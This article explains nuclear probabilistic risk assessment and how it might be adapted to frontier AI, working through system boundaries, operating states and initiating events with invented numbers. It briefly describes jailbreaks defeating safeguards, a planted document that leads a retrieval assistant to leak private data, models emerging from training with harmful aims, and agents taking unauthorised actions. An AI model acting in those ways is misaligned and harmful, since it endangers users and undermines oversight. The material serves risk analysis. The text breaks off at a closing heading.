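# Initiating events, system boundaries and end states in risk models for frontier AI

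## How a nuclear risk model is put together

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complicated installation will have a serious accident and how much harm will follow. Analysts list the ways an accident could unfold, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the frequencies of those that end badly. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries developed the method in the middle of the twentieth century, and nuclear plant operators and regulators now use it in decisions about design, maintenance and licensing. Outside the United States it is usually called probabilistic safety assessment. People who study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have recently taken an interest in it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of five research traditions that AI risk modelling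 can draw on.

Reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate each plant's risk by counting its accidents. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five commercial reactors whose cores were damaged: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Over some 15,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), that comes to about 3.3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, with a confidence interval that spans a factor of ten. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of answers to common questions from staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), objects that this average treats all reactors as interchangeable, when risk depends heavily on how each one works and who runs it.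 But pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to leave usable statistics. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses those statistics to calculate how likely an accident is, even at a plant that has never had one.

### Three questions

The NRC's definition of risk comes from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, which broke risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to that body's study of the Fukushima accident, gives the same definition in symbols as R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}. Here S is a scenario, L is its likelihood, including the uncertainty, and X is its consequences. Risk is the whole set of these triplets. The original notation also has a small c after the closing bracket, which stands for "complete" and means that the set includes every scenario that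 matters.

Many people use a shorter definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequence. This makes comparisons easy but loses information. An accident that kills one person every year and one that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years have the same product, but few governments would treat them alike.

### The parts

A model begins with its initiating events. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines an initiating event as one that disturbs the plant's steady operation and requires a successful response to prevent damage, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which Wheatley and colleagues describe, has more than 200 initiating events, including 67 for loss of coolant, 66 for internal fires, 26 for earthquakes, three for aircraft crashes and one for a solar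 storm. Analysts group the events by the safety systems that must respond to them.

Each initiating event has a frequency, the average number of times it happens in a year. If a plant loses outside power with a frequency of 0.05 per year, the average gap between losses is 20 years. The losses need not be evenly spaced, as Siu and colleagues point out, and two could happen in one winter.

An event tree shows what can happen after an initiating event. The NRC explains it with a parachute jump, in which the jump is the initiating event. The tree first branches on whether the main parachute opens and, if it fails, branches again on whether the reserve opens. The jumper lands safely on two of the three resulting routes and is a casualty on the third. The outcome at the end of a route is its end state. For a reactor, the two basic end states are a safe, stable plant and a damaged core.

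A fault tree works backward from one failure to its possible causes. If the reserve parachute fails, for example, the cause could be a tangled canopy, a broken rip cord, or a dead battery in the device that should have opened the parachute automatically. Event trees give the order of events, and fault trees supply the probabilities at each branch.

The model also needs a boundary. Analysts represent the equipment and operators inside the plant individually, and represent the electricity grid, weather and geology outside it mainly by how often they disrupt the plant. The NRC accordingly separates internal events, which are failures of equipment or people within the plant, from external hazards such as earthquakes and high winds, and it groups internal fires and internal floods separately. This classification is partly a matter of convention. Loss of outside power begins on the grid, but analysts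 have long counted it as an internal event unless something like an earthquake caused it.

A reactor at full power and a reactor with its lid off for refuelling face different hazards and have different equipment available, so analysts divide a plant's year into operating states and assess each one. Leibstadt's PRA has 12 groups of operating states.

### One sequence, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.03 times per reactor-year, or about once in 33 years on average. The backup diesel generators should then start, but in 0.002 of cases none does. The plant now has no alternating current, a condition engineers call station blackout, and the crew has a limited time to restore power before the core overheats. They miss that deadline one time in ten.

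| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.03 × 0.998 | 0.02994 | Safe |
| Generators fail, power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.9 | 0.000054 | Safe |
| Generators fail, power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.000006 | Core damage |

The bottom row is the accident, with a frequency of six in a million per reactor-year. The three rows add up to 0.03 again because every loss of power ends in one of them. Each probability after the first depends on what has already happened. The 0.1 is the chance of a late repair given that the line is down and the generators have failed. If a storm caused both failures, it may also have blocked the road to the plant. An analyst who uses the chance of a late repair under ordinary conditions will therefore underestimate the accident frequency.

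The 0.002 comes from a fault tree. Suppose the plant has two generators, either of which would be enough, and each fails to start two times in a hundred. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases. But the generators may share a fuel tank, and bad fuel would stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the probability of that is 0.0016, the two branches of the tree add up to 0.002. In this made-up plant, the shared tank accounts for four-fifths of the total, so a third generator on the same tank would hardly help.

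Analysts repeat this exercise for each initiating event in a PRA, then add the frequencies of all the sequences that reach the same outcome, as the NRC's short public introduction, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains. The Leibstadt PRA has 309 event trees, 4,260 fault trees, millions of sequences and more than 10,000 pages of documentation.

### Three levels, two frequencies

A PRA can stop at any of three points. A Level 1 analysis ends with damage to the reactor core. Level 2 starts from the core-damage sequences and estimates how much radioactive material escapes from the containment, the strong building around the reactor, and how soon. Level 3 estimates illness and deaths among the public, and economic loss. Uncertainty grows with each level. The NRC considers the systems in a Level 1 model well understood, but Level 2 depends on how violently steam and water escape and how the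 containment holds up, and Level 3 depends on factors such as wind direction.

Most regulatory uses of these models rely on two numbers from the first two levels. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage enough of the fuel in the core that a release could harm people off the site. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the estimated frequency of accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before emergency measures such as evacuation have taken effect. To continue the invented example, if the containment failed early in one in twenty of those core-damage accidents, the blackout sequence would add 0.3 in a million to LERF. Both are surrogate metrics, intermediate outcomes that the NRC uses in place of deaths because they are easier to estimate. The Commission has never approved a formal definition of a large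 release.

In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC explains how it uses the two frequencies when an operator asks to change its plant's licensing basis.

| Per reactor-year | CDF | LERF |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline for the plant's total | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Increase the NRC will consider without a calculated total | under 1 in a million | under 1 in 10 million |
| Increase it will consider only if the total is below the guideline | 1 to 10 in a million | 1 to 10 in 10 million |
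| Increase it would not normally consider | over 10 in a million | over 10 in 10 million |

Suppose the operator of the invented plant wants more time to service its generators, and with the longer outages the chance that they all fail to start would rise from 0.002 to 0.003. The frequency of the blackout sequence would then rise from six to nine in a million. That increase of three in a million falls in the third row, so approval of the request would depend on the plant's total CDF, and therefore on every other sequence in the model.

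The NRC calls these values indicative and keeps its discretion over estimates that fall close to them. It compares them with the mean of the estimate, which can be well above the median. Siu and colleagues give the example of a CDF whose 5th and 95th percentiles are 1 in a million and 100 in a million. If the distribution has the usual skewed (lognormal) shape, its median is 10 in a million and its mean is 27 in a million. During some shutdown work the containment is open, so the LERF guideline no longer makes sense and the operator may instead use a CDF guideline ten times stricter. Other countries set their own guidelines, commonly 1 in 10,000 for old plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, according to Wheatley and colleagues.

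### The Reactor Safety Study

The general scheme goes back to a 1967 proposal by Farmer that engineers consider the whole range of accidents, each with its probability, instead of sorting them into "credible" and "incredible". The NRC put the idea into practice in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). Siu and colleagues call it the first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear power plant, and Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees on a complex engineered system.

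Its results contradicted the engineering opinion of the day. Designers had concentrated on the worst accident they planned for, the sudden break of a large coolant pipe. The study team found that smaller breaks could contribute more to risk. They also found that operators' mistakes and common-cause failures mattered a good deal, as did some equipment that nobody had classed as safety equipment, such as the auxiliary pumps that feed water to the steam generators. Later PRAs drew attention to station blackout, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand one for a specified time.

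Later events and analysis filled gaps in the study. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama happened too late for the study to cover it in more than a cursory way, and the PRAs for the Zion and Indian Point plants later included detailed fire models. Around 1990 a French team looked at reactors during shutdown and low-power running, which analysts had largely ignored because they assumed reactors were safe then. The team found that the core damage frequency in those states could, under some conditions, be comparable to that at full power. The NRC then commissioned shutdown studies of two American plants.

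### Checking the definitions first

Operators write their own PRAs. According to the National Research Council, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines an existing American plant's PRA in detail only when the operator submits it to support a change to the plant's licensing basis. The NRC then judges the model's scope, level of detail, technical soundness and match to the plant as built and run. Scope here means which causes of initiating events and which operating states the model includes.

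A reviewer has good reason to begin there. If the operator claims that its generators fail 0.002 of the time, the reviewer can see that figure and ask for the maintenance records. A sequence that nobody wrote down adds zero to the total, and nothing in the calculation shows that it is missing. If the invented plant also had a flood once in 10,000 years that cut the outside line, drowned both generators and always ended in core damage, that flood would contribute 100 in a million per reactor-year. This is about seventeen times the contribution of the blackout sequence and equals the whole CDF guideline. With floods left out of the scope, the plant would look very safe. It would also pass the test for the longer generator outages, since that test depends on the total.

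Before 2011 the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had PRAs that put the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power, and generally lower during shutdown. The models included station blackouts but covered only internal events, so no earthquake or tsunami could start an accident sequence. They also treated each reactor separately, assuming that a unit that lost power could draw it from a neighbouring unit. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled several units together, and Units 1, 2 and 3 had no neighbour that could supply them. The error lay in the choice of initiating events and in a boundary drawn around a single reactor, however accurate the failure rates for individual pumps and valves may have been.

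No reviewer can certify that a list is complete. Wheatley and colleagues call this perhaps the most fundamental problem of the method, and cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30 percent of the significant accident precursors (events that went part of the way to an accident) in the United States between 2000 and 2010. The NRC responds by allowing gaps where the operator can show that they would not change the decision. If a missing hazard or operating state would change it, and an endorsed technical standard exists, the operator has to model it to that standard.

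Even so, the nuclear analyst has an advantage. A reactor has drawings, a parts list, a licensed purpose and a fence, and nearly all of its worst accidents involve one physical condition, a damaged core. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can identify and specify in advance the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that frontier AI does not meet this condition, because its capabilities are general-purpose and it works in open-ended settings. They conclude that the classical method fits AI poorly without significant adaptation. A developer that releases a general-purpose model does not know all the tasks people will give it, or what other software they will connect it to, and so has no equivalent of Leibstadt's 200 initiating events.

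## Where to draw the boundary of the system

A risk model's system boundary separates what the model represents in detail from what it treats as outside conditions. For a nuclear plant, the fence largely settles where that boundary lies. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent, because one company may train it, another may build a product on it, and a stranger may download and change it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that existing standards give little guidance on where to draw boundaries for such systems, and lists this as an open problem for regulators, developers and standards bodies.

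### An invented example

The choice of boundary can make a risk estimate several times larger or smaller. In an example with invented numbers, a developer offers a hosted model, which stays on its own computers and which customers use over the internet. Each year people make 200 serious attempts to use the model in a cyberattack. The developer's safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, fail to stop 5 percent of them. Attackers who get through succeed 2 percent of the time, and 1 percent of the successful attacks cause more than a billion dollars of harm.

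| Step | Invented value | Events left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempts | 200 a year | 200 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.05 | 10 |
| Attack succeeds | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Harm exceeds $1 billion | 0.01 | 0.002 |

A frequency of 0.002 a year means one such disaster every 500 years on average. As in the station blackout, each probability applies only to the cases that get past the previous step.

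### Five possible boundaries

| What the boundary encloses | Internal failures | Outside conditions | Who could supply data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The model produces dangerous output in tests | Filters, tools, users and victims | The developer and outside testers |
| The system, with its tools, safeguards and interface | A filter misses a request, or a tool has too much access | The number of attackers, and how well victims defend themselves | The developer and the firms that build on its model |
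| Everything one developer trains, uses and releases | Thieves copy a model, or an unreleased model causes an accident | Other developers' models, attackers and victims | The developer, often in confidence |
| All developers | A weakness runs through several firms' models, or blocked attackers move to another firm | Attackers' numbers and skill, and victims' defences | Regulators or a shared reporting body |
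| Society, with its attackers and defenders | Victims patch slowly, or damage spreads from one firm to others | Wars, recessions and other large events | Police, insurers, security firms and victims |

Data are easiest to find when the system is the model alone, because developers already test their models. But Jackson and colleagues point out that benchmark scores mainly indicate whether a capability exists, and are little help in estimating how likely people are to use it or what harm would follow. None of the four numbers in the example describes the model alone. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a neural network with a power grid, where an analyst can list the generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Modern AI models do not divide into components of that kind, so a fault tree for the model alone can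 have only a few branches.

If the boundary includes the whole system, the 0.05 becomes the probability of an internal failure. The analyst can split that failure into causes, such as a filter that missed a coded request or a banned user who opened a second account. The 200 attempts and most of what determines the 0.02 stay outside. The developer has logs of what users asked for and can hire people to attack the safeguards.

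A boundary this wide creates a problem because the system inside it often has several owners. Wisakanto and colleagues describe an assistant that draws its answers from a store of documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the store, and when the assistant retrieves it, the assistant sends private data to someone who should not have it. The firm that trained the model, the firm that built the assistant and the customer who owns the documents may each hold part of the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues note that organisations following one standard, ISO/IEC 42001, are expected to work out whether they are providers, producers or customers of AI. But some companies fill more than one of these roles, and a customer who retrains a model is partly its producer. There is no standard way to list what an AI system depends on or to record who is responsible where two firms' parts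 meet, although some researchers and government agencies have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a parts list for AI.

The third boundary includes everything one developer trains, uses and releases. Suppose the developer in the example also publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. People make 50 serious attempts a year to misuse it. Safeguards stop none of these attempts, because users can remove whatever the developer built in. If the other two probabilities stay the same, this model contributes 50 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year. The developer's total is then 0.012, or about one disaster every 83 years. That is six times the figure for the hosted system alone. The open-weight model accounts for five-sixths of the total, though it receives a quarter as many attempts as the hosted system.

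A boundary around all developers includes the connections between their products and the way they compare themselves with each other. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline, and the baseline is sometimes a competitor's model. If ten releases each add a tenth to the risk of the one before, every developer can call its own increase small, yet the final risk is about 2.6 times the initial risk. Only someone who compares all the releases with a fixed baseline can detect this. No developer has its rivals' logs, and firms are reluctant to hand theirs to a regulator. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested an independent body to collect reports, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model.

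The widest boundary includes the harm itself, but the data on it are poor. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found that attackers publish little about their work and mostly describe their successes, while victims don't report attacks, to protect their reputations, or never notice them. Even with this boundary, the analyst has to leave out some later harms. In one of their scenarios, criminals break into networks and sell the stolen passwords, and most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them. Murray and colleagues modelled the theft in detail, made a rough estimate for one later use (ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and left out the others. They suggest that future work could link the models, so that the outcome of one attack becomes the starting point of the next.

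### What published work has chosen

Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, chose the second boundary. They cover AI systems, including their tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out a task over many steps), because they expect most risk modelling to assess the whole system. The only harms they discuss are catastrophic misuse, through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and some forms of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and the operators cannot promptly stop or correct it.

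Wisakanto and colleagues draw the boundary much further out. Their framework, PRA for AI, traces harm from a system's internal workings, through its contact with other systems and its surroundings, to society. They consider both ends of this chain hard to assess, because a model's internals are difficult to interpret and harms in society have interconnected effects. The middle, where the system meets its immediate setting, is easier to interpret. Assessors define the scope of use at the start and record the system's architecture, setting, intended uses and safeguards. The wide boundary makes the assessment less precise. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood and severity.

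They also criticise safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone who has to make a convincing argument may choose a setting narrower than the one in which people will use the system, and so leave out some of the risk. The same temptation exists in their own framework, because the assessor sets the scope there too. A reviewer can at least compare the written scope with actual use.

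Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI or in security research, draw an unusual boundary in their cyber models. The models extend into society by estimating the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage to victims. But they assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round a closed model's safeguards or by using an altered open-weight model. They therefore leave out the developer's safeguards, even though these come in the middle of the sequence from attacker to damage.

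Murray and colleagues defend leaving safeguards out by citing reports from 2025 that even frontier models could still be jailbroken, meaning that prompts or other tricks could defeat their safeguards. They concluded that determined attackers could reach most capabilities. They also explain that safeguards can be included by multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. In the invented example this probability is 0.05, and omitting it raises the hosted model's figure twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.04 a year.

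A model of this kind can help estimate how much harm a capability could do if safeguards did not hold, but it cannot help a developer decide whether to pay for better filters, because they would not change the estimate. The assumption also becomes less accurate as safeguards improve, and Murray and colleagues expect the omission to matter more over time.

The result is not necessarily an upper limit, however. Participants in the workshop thought that many current methods may give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways in which harm could occur. Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of attack, often narrowing them for accuracy, and acknowledge that estimating the change in total cyber risk would require many more. Leaving out safeguards raises their estimates, while leaving out scenarios lowers the total, and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

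### Operating states

A boundary has to cover time as well as equipment. NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a preliminary draft that the agency does not treat as its official position, tells designers to look for accidents in every operating state, from every hazard inside or outside the plant, and from every source of radioactive material on the site. The same approach would work well for an AI developer. The sources would be every set of weights it holds, including unreleased models and old copies from partway through training. There would be at least three operating states.

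| Operating state | Who or what can start a sequence | Safeguards that may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The model itself, through the tools it has in training; thieves; staff mistakes | Filters for customers, and finished safety training |
| Internal use | The model at work on company systems; staff; thieves | Filters for customers, and checks that happen only at launch |
| Public release | All of these, and outside users | For open weights, almost all of them |

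The analysis should include the period before launch, even though most attackers arrive afterward. Nuclear analysts once left out shutdown for a similar reason, which proved to be a mistake. An AI model has fewer users before launch, but it may also have fewer safeguards. Staff may work with a version that has no filters, and may let it read and change the company's code. A loss of control needs no malicious customer, so it could begin then. Thieves could also copy the hosted model before launch. If all 200 yearly attempts went through the stolen copy, no safeguard would apply and the frequency would again be 0.04 instead of 0.002.

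The total of 0.012 covers only public release. To get a figure for the whole year, a developer would have to estimate the frequencies in the other two states and add them, weighted by the time its models spend in each. A new model can be in training while the previous one is on sale, so the states can overlap, unlike those of a single reactor.

### Open weights and altered models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and it has no logs of what people do with them. The decision to publish falls inside the developer's system boundary. Later events can be placed inside or outside it, and developers have an incentive to leave them out.

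Suppose that 40 of the 50 people who misuse the open-weight model would otherwise have used a rival's open model with the same success. The release then adds only ten attempts, which raises the frequency of attacks by 0.002 a year, although attacks that use the model have a frequency of 0.01 a year. The smaller figure is relevant to a developer deciding whether to publish, because it measures the difference the release makes. It depends heavily on the rival's model, and the rival can make the same argument. Each developer could then report almost no added risk while attackers had two open models to choose from. Someone responsible for the total risk needs the larger figure and a way to avoid counting the same attackers twice.

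Customers and strangers also alter models after release by training them further on their own data, connecting them to new tools or removing the safeguards. A nuclear operator can keep its risk model up to date because the plant seldom changes much without the operator's knowledge. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modern AI with a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. They ask assessors to consider one capability at a time, at the highest level plausible given how people could reconfigure and use the system, and to look for harms this would make possible. Assessors can then include some later alterations within the boundary without having to forecast each one.

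The other remedy is to update the risk model. The workshop participants in Jackson and colleagues generally thought that new evidence should prompt updates, and that a fixed calendar was not enough. Reasons to update include a much more capable release, a new kind of attack or the failure of an assumption. A developer can often notice these things in its logs if it hosts the AI model, but for an open-weight model it has to rely on incident reports and security researchers. Developers with less control over a model are therefore likely to take longer to find out that their risk estimates are wrong.

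### Models that share a weakness

The risk models for Fukushima Daiichi covered each reactor separately, and a developer with several AI models can make the same mistake by assessing each one separately. Its products may share a base model and a filter, so that a single jailbreak works on all of them at once.

When models share a weakness, the average number of disasters per year is still the sum of the models' yearly frequencies, as long as each frequency already includes the days when that weakness causes failures. But the disasters are more likely to happen together, which matters to anyone who has to respond to them. Their combined harm can also exceed a billion dollars when no single attack would cause that much. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a slower example from medicine, in which many healthcare providers adopt similar AI models and a skew in the models' diagnoses disadvantages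 the same patients everywhere.

The arithmetic does go wrong when one model serves as another's backup. Suppose the 0.05 in the example comes from two layers of protection. The hosted model fails to refuse 25 percent of serious attempts, and a second AI model, which screens the answers, misses 20 percent of harmful ones. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 of cases. But if the two models share a base model, the prompts that get past one may also get past the other. In the worst case, every prompt that gets past the screen also gets past the refusals, and both layers fail 20 percent of the time. The frequency of a billion-dollar attack is then 0.008 a year instead of 0.002. Analysts who drew the boundary around the hosted model alone would miss this, because they would treat the screening model only as an outside condition with a good record.

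### Credit for defence

Companies also use AI to find flaws in their software and detect intruders. A developer may want to count this defensive use in its favour, much as nuclear analysts "credit" equipment they rely on to stop an accident sequence. Suppose defenders' use of AI cuts the chance of a successful attack from 0.02 to 0.015. The hosted model's figure would fall to 0.0015 and the open-weight model's to 0.0075, reducing the developer's total by a quarter, from 0.012 to 0.009.

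Murray and colleagues give no such credit. They expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and say that others could easily extend the models to include defence. An earlier proposal by Jackson and several co-authors represents defensive capabilities separately in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities.

Leaving defence out altogether is hard to justify if a risk model's boundary includes society, because that amounts to assuming that defenders never respond. But reducing the risk estimate to account for defensive tools requires evidence that potential victims have installed them and that they work against the attacks in question. A test in which an AI model finds software flaws is not enough evidence, because somebody still has to repair the flaws before an attacker uses them.

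The same improvement in defence can easily be counted more than once. If the 0.02 comes from recent attacks, it already reflects any AI the victims were using. If three developers each claim the whole reduction, a regulator who adds their figures will overstate the total reduction. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers weigh a model's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to release it. A developer that has already lowered its risk estimate for better defence should not also list that improvement as a benefit.

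### Attackers who switch models

A regulator can't get a reliable total by adding up the risk figures from every developer, because attackers can move from one developer to another. Adding works fairly well for nuclear plants, since a broken pipe at one plant does not spread to another.

If a second developer had published the open-weight model, the first developer would report 0.002 a year for its hosted model, the second would report 0.01, and the regulator would again get 0.012. But if five of the ten attackers who get past the first developer's safeguards each year also use the open-weight model in the same attack, both developers count those five attacks. The sum is then based on 60 attacks a year with unrestricted access to a model when there are only 55, and the correct frequency is 0.011.

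The error can also go the other way. Suppose the first developer makes its safeguards perfect, so its figure drops to zero, and the ten attackers it newly stops all turn to the open-weight model. That model now faces 60 attempts a year and its frequency rises to 0.012, which leaves society as exposed as before. But if the second developer still uses last year's count of 50, the regulator's sum falls to 0.01 and appears to show an improvement. Some attackers may also split their work, taking harmless-looking pieces from each of several models. No developer would then record a serious attempt, and the attack would be missing from every figure.

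Murray and colleagues avoid the double counting by estimating how many attackers there are and how often each one attacks, so an attack counts once however many models it involves. However, nobody can tell from the result what each developer's model contributed. To find out, an analyst would have to follow each attacker from the first model tried to the next one after a refusal, but each developer's logs stop at the refusal.

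## What starts a harmful sequence, and how often

The cyberattack example began with 200 serious attempts a year. An analyst could have begun earlier, with the release of the model, or later, when an attacker gets past the safeguards. The starting point determines what the analyst must count, which safeguards appear in the event tree, and which are already reflected in the initial frequency.

### Finding initiating events in a reactor

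The NRC's guidance on new reactors describes how a committee advising the US Atomic Energy Commission looked for possible accidents in the late 1940s. Edward Teller, the committee's first chairman, recalled that members asked the planner of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would rule it out. The members then tried to imagine a worse one, and if they could, they judged the planner's analysis inadequate. By 1959 Clifford Beck, of the Commission's regulatory staff, had written that nobody could define a credible accident objectively or be sure of having examined them all.

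The regulators turned to lists, and in 1966 the Commission published examples of accidents for applicants to address. From 1975 NRC staff worked from a standard review plan for water-cooled reactors. Lists are less useful for reactors cooled by molten salt or helium, so NRC staff now want applicants for those designs to start with "a blank sheet of paper". The staff argue that people who begin with an existing list carry over assumptions from older plants and spend their time deciding which entries apply instead of asking which are missing.

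In October 2024 the NRC published a later draft of the guidance as proposed Regulatory Guide 1.254, and it has since answered public comments and issued the final guide. The final text keeps the blank-sheet rule, and the NRC still treats compliance as voluntary. The guide covers applications under Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactor types that the agency completed in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

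Under the industry standard that the NRC follows, analysts define an initiating event by the change in the plant's condition that calls for a response, not by its cause. A flood, a worn bearing and a careless technician can each stop the same pump and so lead to the same initiating event.

One of several ways to find initiating events is to work backward from the outcome. For a nuclear reactor, the analyst writes "release of radioactive material" at the top of a page and asks what would have to happen first. The fuel would have to overheat, for instance, which would require the reactor to produce too much heat or lose its cooling. Cooling could fail because a pipe broke or the pumps stopped. The analyst continues until every entry at the bottom is a disturbance whose frequency somebody can estimate.

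Analysts can check whether the list covers every unplanned shutdown recorded at similar plants. Failure analysis works in the opposite direction from the diagram. The analyst supposes that one piece of equipment fails, works out what the rest of the plant would do, and then repeats this for the next piece.

The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, recommend applying failure analysis to whole systems when a design is new. They also suggest a method from the chemical industry, in which a team goes through a process and considers what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high or ran backwards. Their simplest suggestion is to ask "how could I make this system fail". The NRC's staff want at least three people on the search team, so that the list doesn't depend on how one person thinks.

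### Grouping, screening and counting

A search of this kind produces far more events than analysts want to model individually, so they group events that need the same response. They add up the frequencies within each group and usually treat every event as if it were as demanding as the worst one.

They also screen out events too rare to matter. Suppose an aircraft is expected to hit a particular reactor building once in 100 million years. Even if every such crash damaged the core, crashes would add only a ten-thousandth of the NRC's guideline for core damage frequency, so the analyst can leave them out without knowing how the building would hold up. The frequency of an initiating event is an upper limit on the frequency of any accident that follows from it, because the probabilities later in the tree cannot exceed one.

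To estimate a frequency by counting, analysts divide the number of events by the operating time. If a group of similar plants lost outside power 15 times in 500 reactor-years, the frequency is 0.03 per reactor-year, the figure in the earlier example. If an event has never happened, analysts commonly count it as half an event rather than zero, which gives 0.001 per reactor-year over 500 reactor-years.

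### Six candidates for AI

An initiating event for AI would be most useful if it had the properties that make nuclear initiating events work. It should happen at a definite time, be countable over a year, and come before the safeguards that the event tree is meant to test. Analysts should also be able to sort all such events into groups that together leave no large gap.

| Candidate | Happens at a definite time | Countable per year | Comes before the safeguards | Groups into a full list |
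|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability exists | No, it develops gradually and then lasts | At most once per model | Yes | Partly, by capability |
| A developer releases a model | Yes | Yes, but only a few a year | Before filters and bans, after testing | Yes |
| Someone attempts an attack | Yes, once analysts define an attempt | Yes, with gaps | Yes | Partly, by attacker, target and method |
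| Someone gets past a safeguard | Yes | Only where somebody notices | No | Partly, by technique |
| Training produces harmful aims | No | At most once per training run, and hard to observe | Yes | No |
| An AI agent takes an unauthorised action | Yes, if its limits are written down | Yes, from logs | Before monitoring and shutdown, after training | Partly, by the limit it broke |

A capability is a poor choice of initiating event, although many developers' safety policies are based on capabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion to the cyber report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, point out that those policies set thresholds for capabilities but not for risk. Jackson and colleagues likewise describe capabilities as sources of risk. A model that can write malicious software always has that ability, but the ability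 causes no harm until somebody uses it. Similarly, a nuclear accident requires fuel in the core, but analysts don't list the fuel's presence as an initiating event.

Training that produces harmful aims has the same defect and is harder to detect. A model could come out of training with a tendency to pursue goals its developer did not intend, and keep it for as long as the model is in use. This would be a hidden fault, like a generator that has seized since its last test. Nuclear analysts put such faults inside the tree, as probabilities that a safeguard is already broken when it is needed.

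A model's release is easy to date and count, and it suits the decision a developer has to make, but nothing goes wrong at the moment of release. An analyst who uses release as the initiating event has to put everything that matters about timing (how many attackers turn up and how long the model stays available) into the branches of the event tree, which are supposed to contain probabilities.

The remaining candidates for the initiating event are an attempt, for deliberate misuse, and an unauthorised action, for loss of control. Neither is perfect. Someone has to decide what counts as an attempt, and an agent's unauthorised actions can be counted only if someone has specified what the agent (an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools) is allowed to do. An operator who told an agent to "tidy up the server" would have trouble deciding whether deleting an old database was unauthorised.

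### Turning lasting conditions into yearly rates

Conditions that last, or that arise once per model, can still enter a yearly calculation. The analyst needs to know how often the condition begins, how long it lasts, and how often something goes wrong while it lasts:

events per year = new conditions per year × years each one lasts × events per year while it lasts

In an invented example, a developer deploys two new models each year and retires each after six months. One model in a hundred has harmful aims after training, and such a model would take ten serious unauthorised actions per year of service. The developer then deploys an average of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 such models a year. Each is in service for half a year, so the frequency of serious unauthorised actions is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 a year. An open-weight model has no retirement date, so its duration in the formula is however long people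 keep using it.

The 0.1 is correct as a long-run average, but the chance of at least one such action in a given year is only about 2 percent in the example. The actions come in batches, because a flawed model produces about five and a sound one produces none. If they came independently at a steady 0.1 a year, the chance would be nearly 10 percent. For a harm that society could suffer only once, such as a permanent loss of control, treating 0.1 as the yearly chance would overstate it about fivefold.

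An assessor can make the opposite mistake and leave out time. According to Murray and colleagues, assessors who use PRA for AI multiply the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows. The probability of misuse depends on the period the assessor assumes. For the hosted model in the running example, a billion-dollar attack has a probability of about 0.2 percent in one year and about 2 percent in ten. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the model could therefore put it in different likelihood bands if they assume different periods.

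### Starting at the attempt or at the bypass

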